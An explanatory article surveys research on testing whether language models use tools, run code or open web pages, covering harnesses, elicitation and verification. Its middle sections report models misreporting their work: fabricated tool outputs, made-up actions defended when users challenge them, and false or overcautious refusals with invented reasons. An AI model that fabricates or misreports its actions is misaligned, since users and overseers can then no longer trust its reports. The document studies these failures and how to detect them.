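# Can a single prompt show whether a language model can use tools, run code or make web requests?

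## What happens when a language model uses a tool, and what counts as a single prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These products can also search the web, run code, edit files and send email, but the language model only writes text, and other software carries out the actions.

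In a single-prompt test, the tester sends a model one message and judges the model by what follows. People often test this way for the ability to run code or open web pages, and if they see neither happen, they conclude that the model can't do such things. Whether that conclusion holds depends heavily on the software between the model and the outside world, most of which the tester never sees.

### The tool-call loop

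A tool is an outside program that a model can ask for, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model asks by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Around the model sits a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that describes the tools to the model, reads its tool calls, executes them and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, puts the division of labour in one line: "The model never runs anything on its own." The loop goes like this:

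1. The harness sends the model the user's message, together with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with an ordinary answer or with one or more tool calls.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, now with the tool call and its result added.
5. The model replies again. Another tool call starts another round, and a reply without one normally ends the loop.

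OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same flow for that company's models. It adds that OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's own words, and bills them as input tokens. A model therefore learns which tools it has from these descriptions. For example, mcp-server-fetch, a package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, provides a tool for fetching web pages. In the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the tool's description says that the model originally had no internet access and was advised to tell users so, but that "this tool now grants you internet access". The same model could therefore truthfully say in one program that it can't open web pages, and open them in another.

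A harness can be very small. Real Python's *Build an AI Agent From Scratch in Python* builds a working loop with tool calls in about 90 lines. A harness can also be hidden from the user. Some tools run in the user's own software, but others, including Claude's web search and code execution, run on the provider's servers. Anthropic explains that one request to those servers may trigger several searches before any response comes back. The response includes a record of what ran, but whether the user sees it depends on the application. The server also limits the number of rounds in its loop, and when a run reaches that limit, the server returns it marked as paused. The developer has to send the conversation back for the work to continue, so a tester who treats the paused response as final is judging unfinished work.

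The model produces only text, so it can also write a sentence reporting the result of a tool that never ran. This is called fabricated tool use.

### Where the loop came from

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early form of the loop in *ReAct*. They prompted Google's PaLM-540B to repeatedly produce a thought, then an action, and then read an observation. An action is a command to something outside the model, and the observation is what comes back. A thought is free-form reasoning that changes nothing outside the model. In their notation, the model at time *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, the record of all observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L* is a thought, which produces no observation and is added to the context for the next round.

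For factual questions, the model with ReAct could take three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The researchers stopped each attempt after seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and after five on FEVER, a set of claims to check. ReAct scored higher than the same model reasoning without tools on FEVER (60.9% to 56.3%) but lower on HotpotQA (27.4% to 29.4%). In a sample of failed HotpotQA attempts, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Of ReAct's failures, 23% came from searches that turned up nothing useful and 47% from reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

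Researchers have since disputed why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that its success on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game, came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from mixing reasoning with action. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it doesn't apply to the loop itself, which later systems have kept.

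In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to write tool calls in the middle of its sentences. Software paused the model at each call, ran the tool and pasted in the result. The model could make at most one call per input. It could not feed one tool's output into another or reword a search that had returned nothing useful. These were limits of that method, and current models routinely do both.

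### A worked example: the title of a web page

Suppose a user gives Claude the address of an article and asks for the page's title. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents the parts of this exchange. The harness lists a tool named `web_fetch`, and the model writes a call to it with a single input, `url`, containing the address. Anthropic's server retrieves the page and returns its text, the retrieval time and a title, which is "Article Title" in the company's sample. The model reads the result and gives the user that title.

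We can measure the length of that interaction in turns, steps or tokens. A turn is one message from the user and the model's complete response to it, so this was one turn. A step is one action by the model and the result it gets back, so the fetch was one step. Tokens are the text that the model read and wrote. In Anthropic's sample, which asks for an analysis of the article instead of its title, the model read 25,039 tokens and wrote 931. The total depends mostly on the size of the page. An average web page of 10 kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens, and a documentation page ten times as large is about 25,000. Asking for the title of a short page would use a small fraction of the sample's tokens, but it would still be one turn and one step.

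The same message can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. This tool does not support pages that a browser has to build with JavaScript, and for security it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. A tester who chose an unsupported page would see no title, even though the model had called the tool correctly.

### Two meanings of "one-shot"

People often call a test like this "one-shot", which is confusing because the term has two meanings. In research on prompting, it usually means that the prompt contains one worked example of the task. Yao and colleagues use it this way when they report that ReAct, with only one or two examples, beat systems trained on 1,000 to 100,000 task instances. The margin was 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In everyday use, "one-shot" means a single exchange, and Anthropic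 uses it in that sense for simple questions and answers that need no tool.

The two meanings are independent. A tester can send one message with no examples in it, or hold a long conversation that opens with one example. Neither meaning limits the number of steps. Tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop can take many actions, so a "one-shot" prompt in the research sense often began a fairly long run.

### One message, many steps

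A single message can set off many steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an agent is a model whose harness lets it take actions). A typical session had about four turns. Each message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

How much a model does in response to a message also varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. In typical novice sessions, a message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The gap appeared within every kind of work. This is a correlation, and experts may well bring different problems even within one kind of work. Still, a short response to one vague message from a novice may not show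 the model's limit.

Most turns take little time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Developers now build agents for much longer jobs, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (November 2026) covers tasks that take days or weeks. The loop continues for as long as the model keeps writing tool calls, unless the harness sets a limit, such as a maximum number of steps or a token budget (the most text that a model may read and write before a test stops). One message can therefore start a run of hundreds of steps.

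Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with three tools: a command line, a file editor and a way to declare the task finished. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict properties of molecules from the names of the compounds. It first installed a chemistry package, which would not load because of a version conflict. It then installed Java, looked up and installed a program that turns chemical names into structures, and had a structure to work with by its 18th step. The model did all this without receiving a second message. Someone watching only the first few steps would have seen little besides a failed installation.

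These models date from 2025, and newer ones are stronger. Six of the seven took an average of 12.6 steps per task. The paper calls each step a "turn", which is a common source of confusion. A long run doesn't prove skill, since the seventh and weakest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged 23.7 steps but got less done. Under 3% of its steps went to each kind of useful activity that the researchers tracked.

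| Setting | Messages from the user | Steps | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample web fetch (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 | about 26,000 tokens |
| Sandbox tasks (Cheng and colleagues) | 1 | 12.6 on average for the six stronger models | 8,900 to 17,000 tokens on average, depending on the model |
| Typical Claude Code session (Anthropic) | about 4 | about 10 per message | about 2,400 words written per message |

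A model can take more steps without using more tokens. When Cheng and colleagues put long documents into the sandbox as files, so that the model could search them instead of reading them whole, one model's use fell from about 100,000 tokens per question to 13,000. Between 37% and 51% of the tokens in the sandbox runs came from the environment, as output from commands and programs, rather than from the model.

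### Connected, able and inclined

If a single-prompt test shows no tool use, we can't tell from that result whether no tool was connected, the model could not use the tool, or it could but did not. The second possibility concerns capability, which is what a model can do under some reasonable set of conditions. The third concerns propensity, which is how often a model does something under given conditions without being made to.

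Programmers can test the three separately with a setting that OpenAI calls `tool_choice`. "None" imitates a model with no tools connected. "Required" forces at least one tool call, which tests whether the model can write a sensible call, but not whether it uses the result well. "Auto", the default, lets the model make no calls, one or several, so it measures propensity. Chat users usually have no such setting and may not know whether any tool is connected.

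Connecting a tool can by itself change a model's score considerably. Cheng and colleagues ran the same models with and without the sandbox, and GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% with it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%, so a connected tool doesn't help a model that uses it badly. The researchers' instructions urged the models to use the computer, which makes these results better evidence about capability than about propensity.

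The Toolformer experiments clearly separate a model's ability to use a tool from its tendency to use one. Schick and colleagues gave their model a set of factual questions, WebQuestions, and varied one rule in the software that turned the model's word probabilities into text. Under the ordinary rule, a tool call began only when the marker that opens one was the single most likely next token, and the model called a tool on 8.5% of questions. When the marker needed only to be among the three most likely tokens, the figure was 99.3%, and among the ten most likely it was 100%. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. The model had no further training between these tests, so it already had the ability to use the tool under the ordinary rule. A tester who asked it one randomly chosen question under that rule would have had a better than 90% chance of seeing no tool call.

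Some of that restraint was reasonable, because under the ordinary rule the model tended to skip the tool on questions it answered better than average without one. Anthropic describes similar behaviour in Claude, which fetches a page when the user points to one and answers general questions directly. A general-knowledge question is therefore a poor test of whether Claude can open a web page.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and missing one could have serious consequences. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, tools such as a command line or internet access, several attempts from which the tester keeps the best, a better harness, and groups of models that criticise each other's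 work. Further training can serve the same purpose. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under-elicitation occurs when the way of testing produces a result below what the model could have done. Typing one message into a chat window, without considering tools, harness or repeat attempts, involves hardly any elicitation.

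## Do a model's own words show whether it ran code or opened a web page?

Someone who tests a model in a chat window often has little to go on except what the model writes about itself, and that text doesn't settle whether the model ran code or can open web pages. Nothing in the tool-call loop forces the text to match what the harness did, so a model can write "I ran this and got 42" when no code ran, or "I cannot browse the internet" when it has a browser.

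A correct answer doesn't prove that the model ran the code either. A model can often predict the output of a short program without running it, much as a programmer can by reading the code.

### False claims in chats without tools

The clearest cases come from chats with no tools connected, because any claim to have used one is then false. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The chat site gave the models no search, code interpreter or file uploads. The researchers used language models to pick out candidates from 11,429 conversations containing Python code, then read 754 of them. In 450, the user's request assumed an ability the assistant lacked, most often reading from the internet (221 conversations). Running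 code was involved in 84.

One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The model wrote a Python script and, beneath it, a block labelled "Output" with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one contains a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list. In another conversation, the model wrote that it had reviewed a file on GitHub. In a third, it listed "key points" from a documentation page, but they described a different method from the one on the page.

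Some made-up results leave no such trace. A user playing a chess-like game asked the model to call a random function that would return a number from 1 to 8. The model wrote that the function had returned 3. Several turns later, after the user pressed it on how the function worked, it described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". A real random function could also have returned 3, so the user could not have known from the number alone that the model had made it up.

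O'Brien and colleagues searched the 450 conversations for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to", and found one in only 30.7%. The share was 62.9% for requests for images and other non-text output, 35.7% for requests to run code and 25.3% for requests that needed internet access. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can fake a summary of a web page in text much more easily than it can fake a picture. The researchers also left out many conversations in which the user accepted a program instead of a picture or a result, which raises the refusal rates for images and code.

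### False claims when tools are available

Models can still make such claims when they have tools connected. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models as agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Apart from the calendar, the tools always gave the same output for the same input, so Gurram could recompute what each call should have returned. A replay reproduced all 10,396 logged results.

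Under a fixed rule, a run counted as fabricated tool use if no tool had returned anything but the answer reported a result or an action that needed a tool. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent did not count. Most models had 200 runs each, but GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3-mini had 50 each.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
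| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |

These rates are lower bounds. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the runs without a tool call, it flagged many that the rule had missed and put the rate for Gemini-2.0-Flash at 65.5%. Most of the models are old, and the newest date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how often current models do this.

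Gurram's harness used the ReAct loop, in which a model writes a line starting with "Action" to call a tool and one starting with "Final Answer" to finish. The harness didn't make the model stop after an action and wait for the result, so a model could call a tool for the weather in Mumbai and then, in the same output, write a final answer containing a predicted temperature. When the harness found both lines, it accepted the final answer and ended the run before executing the action. The proprietary models wrote an action and a final answer together in 462 of their 469 runs without an executed call.

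In those 462 runs, the model had asked for a tool. Someone who saw only that no tool ran might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't or wouldn't use one, and someone who saw only the answer might wrongly conclude that the tool had worked.

A different interface can change the result. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model writes calls in a structured format. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular harness. Developers could prevent much of the fabrication by stopping the model's output after each action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run.

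To test whether the results depended on using simulated tools, Gurram also ran a pilot with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with each kind of tool. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference within the 10-point margin set in advance. GPT-4.1 did not meet that standard on its own, and its rate fell by 8.8 points with real tools. The pilot used a looser definition of fabrication, counting any confident answer without a successful tool call, which can include honest answers from memory.

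### Why fabricated answers can score well

A grader who reads only the answer may reward fabrication. Gurram scored 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. A substring check, which looked in the answer for words from a stored reference text, accepted 63.4% of the runs. A validator that used the trace (the record of the run) accepted 5.6%. It checked whether the right tools had run with the right inputs, whether the calendar or other records had changed as they should, and whether the values in the answer matched the tools' output.

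The gap arose because the reference texts only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An invented forecast for Mumbai could pass the substring check just by naming the city. In 94% of these runs, the model had not executed any tool.

People can make the same mistake. Three annotators judged answers against the same kind of description, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 of 85 runs. In eight of these, no tool had executed but the answer described a plausible result. Gurram compared all 18 with the recomputed tool outputs, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. Gurram developed the validator while inspecting some of the same runs, so it isn't entirely independent of the data. However, changing its scoring choices one at a time never moved overall accuracy by more than 2.7 points, far too little to explain a 58-point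 gap.

### Newer models and tools that fail

In 2025, the AI research lab Transluce found that a later model, OpenAI's o3, frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users, and justified them elaborately when users confronted it (quoted in O'Brien et al.). Asking "did you really run that?" is therefore a weak check. It worked in the chess-like game, but o3 could respond with a more detailed false story.

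OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more recent measurements. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort. This included false reports of completed actions, tool access and checks. In another test, the search tool was unavailable for a task that would normally need it, and Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the results don't give the rate in ordinary use. They do show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, though the ratios imply that Astra's rate was above zero in both tests.

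A model's report can also be false when a tool did run. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then returned nothing usable. The questions were about fictional details, such as the balance of an invented bank account, so the model could not know the answers from training. In 14.1% of 688 cases, it either stated a value the tool had not supplied or declined to answer for an invented reason.

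The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. It was 0% when the tool returned an explicit error status and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the overall rate dropped to 0.87%. The main experiment tested one model from 2025 with simulated tools, although three other models showed a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. A model's statements can evidently become more reliable when the harness reports errors clearly and the instructions give the model a way to report failure.

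### False denials

A model's web access depends on which tools are connected to it, so even an accurate "I cannot browse the internet" applies only to the program in which the model wrote it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the models on the WildChat site could have had web search if the site's developers had connected it.

A model's stated reasons for refusing can also be wrong. One WildChat user asked for help collecting data from a website, and the model refused, saying that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. It didn't mention that it had no internet access. Another model declined to run code to decode a cipher. When the user insisted, it wrote that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment", although it had no environment to run code in.

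Sethi and colleagues measured how often a model falsely denied what its tool could do after the tool returned a garbled value. For example, the model might write "I am not able to access account balances" when its tool was designed to look them up. Such answers were rare, at 0% to 1.74% depending on the instructions, but they were easy to miscount. In another 336 cases, the tool didn't offer the requested information, so the model was right to say so, but the model that graded the answers labelled some of these refusals false. A human annotator checked ten such labels and confirmed none of them. A grader needs to know which tools the model had and what they could do to tell a false denial from a true one.

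A connected tool can also lead a model to understate what it can do without one. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool connected, but only 63.5% with a related but unnecessary tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed) with no tool connected, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

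The 35-point drop includes every kind of wrong answer, not just false denials. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, called the unnecessary tool in 76% of cases, which probably accounts for many of its errors. The effect also varied greatly between models, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool connected. After a successful tool call in the same conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost, but they missed 232 other questions they had previously answered correctly. Neither experiment measured how often a model with a working browser denies having one.

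### What does prove that a tool ran

Proving that a model ran code or opened a web page requires evidence beyond the model's own account, such as a harness log, the log of the server that the tool contacted, or a value that the model could not have known without running the tool.

A harness log is the most direct evidence, and Gurram recommends recording the executed calls and their results, then checking answers against them. The harness must write this log, because an "Output" block in an answer is text from the model. In one WildChat conversation, a user repeatedly asked to see a log file, and the model eventually made up its contents.

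Testers also need to check what each call did. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent and found that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls, or about 8%, were invalid. At least one invalid call appeared in 43.9% of the runs. The researchers call these "hallucinated" tool calls, but they differ from fabricated tool use because the model did issue them. Most referred to files, folders or pieces of Python code that didn't exist. The harness rejected about half of the invalid calls, and the rest failed when they ran. An invalid call therefore shows that the model tried to use a tool, but not that the tool did the work. Runs with invalid calls can still succeed, since 32.3% of the successful runs contained at least one.

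Even a call that runs without error may not support the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking included using a calculator tool to avoid citations. A tester who only counted tool calls would miss this. In another of Gurram's experiments, the harness secretly changed one input to the first call, for example from London to Manchester. When the altered calls ran without errors, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change.

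Chat users usually can't see the harness log. They can still test for web access with a value that the model can't guess:

1. The tester generates a random string of 32 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and puts it on a plain-text page on a server whose log the tester can read.
2. The page gets a new, random address that appears nowhere else, so that neither the model's training data nor a search engine contains it.
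3. The tester sends the model the full address and asks for the string on the page. The string itself must not appear in the message or in the address.
4. The tester compares the answer with the page and looks for a matching request in the server log.

There are 16<sup>32</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible strings, so a correct guess is practically impossible. In the chess-like game, a guess had a one in eight chance of matching a real random number.

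| Request in the server log? | Model's answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct string | Software fetched the page, and its text reached the model |
| Yes | Wrong string or none | Software fetched the page, but the text didn't reach the model or the model didn't report it correctly |
| No | Wrong string, presented as the page's content | Fabricated tool use |
| No | "I cannot open web pages" | No fetch in this test, for a reason still unknown |
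| No | Correct string | The string leaked or came from a stored copy, so the tester should repeat the test with a new string and address |

A correct string proves that the page's text reached the model, but not that the model requested the page. Some harnesses may automatically fetch any address in a user's message and add the text to the conversation without a tool call. Only the harness log can show whether the model made a tool call.

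A test for code execution needs a calculation that the model can't realistically do in text. For example, the tester can write a script that starts with a fresh random string and applies SHA-256 a million times. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a seemingly random string of 64 characters. A laptop can run the script in about a second, but working through it in text would take billions of small operations. The tester runs the script separately and compares the result with the model's. If they match, a computer did the calculation. If the model reports an unrelated string, it probably made the string up, but it may have run an altered version of the script, which the tester can check in the harness log.

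## If tools are connected, does a model use them without being told to?

If a tester asks for a random string from a web page, the model can answer only by fetching the page. With most prompts, though, the model can answer from memory, work the problem out in text or call a tool, and models differ widely in which they do.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 500 requests to describe things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model could search the web but didn't have to. They also ran every request with search switched off and with search required. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy.

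| Model | Requests on which it chose to search | Score with its own choices | Score without search | Score with search required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-27B | 92% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
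| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Mistral's model never searched on its own, so a tester who sent it any one of the 500 requests could have concluded that it had no web access. But when the researchers required a search, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.83, which shows that it could use the tool well. The harness also differed somewhat between models, so the table compares each model and its harness together.

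### Missed calls and unnecessary calls

A model can skip a tool call it needs or make one it doesn't. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes the consequences of each error. An unnecessary call wastes time and money, and it can do irreversible damage if the tool sends an email or executes code. A missed call can lead the model to give a confident but wrong answer to a question it could only get right by looking it up.

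*OverAct* (2026) turns these costs into a rule. Let *p* be the model's implicit estimate of the probability that it needs the tool, *c*<sup>−</sup> the cost of a missed call and *c*<sup>+</sup> the cost of an unnecessary one. Calling has the lower expected cost when *p* × *c*<sup>−</sup> is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*<sup>+</sup>, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*<sup>+</sup> / (*c*<sup>+</sup> + *c*<sup>−</sup>). If *c*<sup>−</sup> is nine times *c*<sup>+</sup>, the model should call whenever *p* is above 10%. A model with that threshold will make many unnecessary calls, while one that assigns a high cost to calling will miss some calls it needed.

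A tool call may not help even when the model needs it. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling answers to 350 of Wu and colleagues' requests, and search improved 44% of them. It answered the other 150 well, and search made 32% of those answers worse. With a calculator optional, Llama-3.2-3B called it on 97% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, and got only 2% right. When Wu and colleagues kept its calls on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. Frequent tool calls are therefore poor evidence that a model can use a tool.

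### Seven models with a computer

Unlike a search tool, a computer can do almost anything that a program can. The sandbox experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether models would find uses for a virtual computer in work that isn't normally about coding. It had internet access, Python and some basic scientific packages, and the models had to install anything else themselves. The questions covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents, and instructions with strict rules about form.

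The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, when it had the sandbox.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
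| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The paper slightly overstates how consistent the gains were when it describes the six stronger models (all but Qwen3-4B-Instruct) as improving across all domains. Of their 36 results, 32 rose and four fell, two of them by a large amount.

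Some of the gains came from using code on tasks where few testers would expect it. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a program to count characters and compare words, and its first attempt at the sentences failed the check. It then wrote a second program to try combinations of sentence templates, and by the 13th step it had 363 sets that met both rules.

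The researchers measured what the models used the computer for by searching their commands for patterns such as `pip install`, which installs a package, or `grep`, which searches a file.

| Share of steps that included | Six stronger models | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests or package installs | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| File operations | 21.1% | 2.9% |
| Numerical computation | 12.5% | 2.9% |
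| Average steps per task | 12.6 | 23.7 |

The stronger models adapted their tool use to the subject. Computation appeared in 43.4% of their steps in mathematics, and web requests or installs in 18.4% of their steps in chemistry. Runs were shortest in biomedicine, where GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 did worse, at 6.5 steps on average. Across all subjects, web requests and installs made up 6.2% of an average of 12.6 steps, or less than one per task, so many runs probably had none.

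Such actions can come late in a run. In the chemistry run described earlier, the model tried to install a package at step 1 but didn't use `curl`, a command that makes web requests, until step 12. It used it to get the latest version number of OPSIN, the program that turned the chemical names into structures, from GitHub. Someone watching for an explicit web request who stopped after ten steps would have missed it, although the package installs had already used the internet.

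All of this behavior was partly prompted, because the system message stated that the models "MUST write code to a file and execute it" and prohibited answers they had not computed. It also invited them to install packages and use external data. But nobody told the chemistry model to install Java or look for OPSIN.

The weak model struggled largely because it lacked practice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in the sandbox, on general reading tasks with the documents stored as files, and rewarded it only for its answers. Its average run shortened from 23.7 steps to 7.0, and its mathematics score in the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.0% that the trained model scored without the sandbox.

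### How often models miss the calls they need

To count missed calls, researchers have to decide which questions need a tool, and that depends on the model. A small model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a large model gets right unaided. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each model. They asked the model each question ten times with no tool connected, and counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. They then connected a tool and recorded whether the model called it.

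The test used four small open models and two sets of questions. One set had 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and long chains of operations, and came with a calculator. The other was TruthfulQA, 817 factual questions, with a search tool. The models either used a tool they didn't need or didn't use one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

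Those figures combine missed and unnecessary tool calls, but each rate can also be calculated separately from the paper's counts. Here, missed calls are given as a share of the questions that needed a tool, and unnecessary calls as a share of those that didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic: missed | Arithmetic: unnecessary | TruthfulQA: missed | TruthfulQA: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
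| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model missed more than half of the calls it needed. A tester who asked one of these models a question it couldn't reliably answer alone would usually have seen no tool call. However, the study defines need strictly. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten without a calculator has fairly little reason to use one, but the study still counts not using it as a missed call. The models are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

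### How often models call tools they don't need

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models also call tools they don't need. Their paper, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France. A hard one might ask about an invented event recorded only in the tool's database, or for the product of two numbers in the billions. Without instructions about when to use the tools, six models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone.

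Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested more capable models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They classed a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and as hard otherwise.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Easy: accuracy without and with tools | Hard: accuracy without and with tools |
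|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 11.2%, 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0%, 86.5% | 11.9%, 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0%, 72.8% | 23.4%, 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 9.0%, 20.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95.2%, 90.2% | 26.1%, 54.5% |

Most of these models called tools about as often on easy problems as on hard ones, so their tool use depended little on need. Zeng and colleagues call this overuse, but the table also shows a good deal of underuse. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls per hard problem, so at least 80% of its attempts at those problems included no call.

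The changes in accuracy may not all come from tool use. GLM-4.6 called a tool in at most 10% of its attempts at hard problems, yet its accuracy on them rose by 28 points, far more than those calls could explain. One likely cause is that the researchers sorted the problems by how well the model did without tools. Some problems would then count as hard partly because the model was unlucky, and it would tend to do better on them the next time with or without a tool. Good luck in the first attempts probably accounts for part of the fall on easy problems in the same way.

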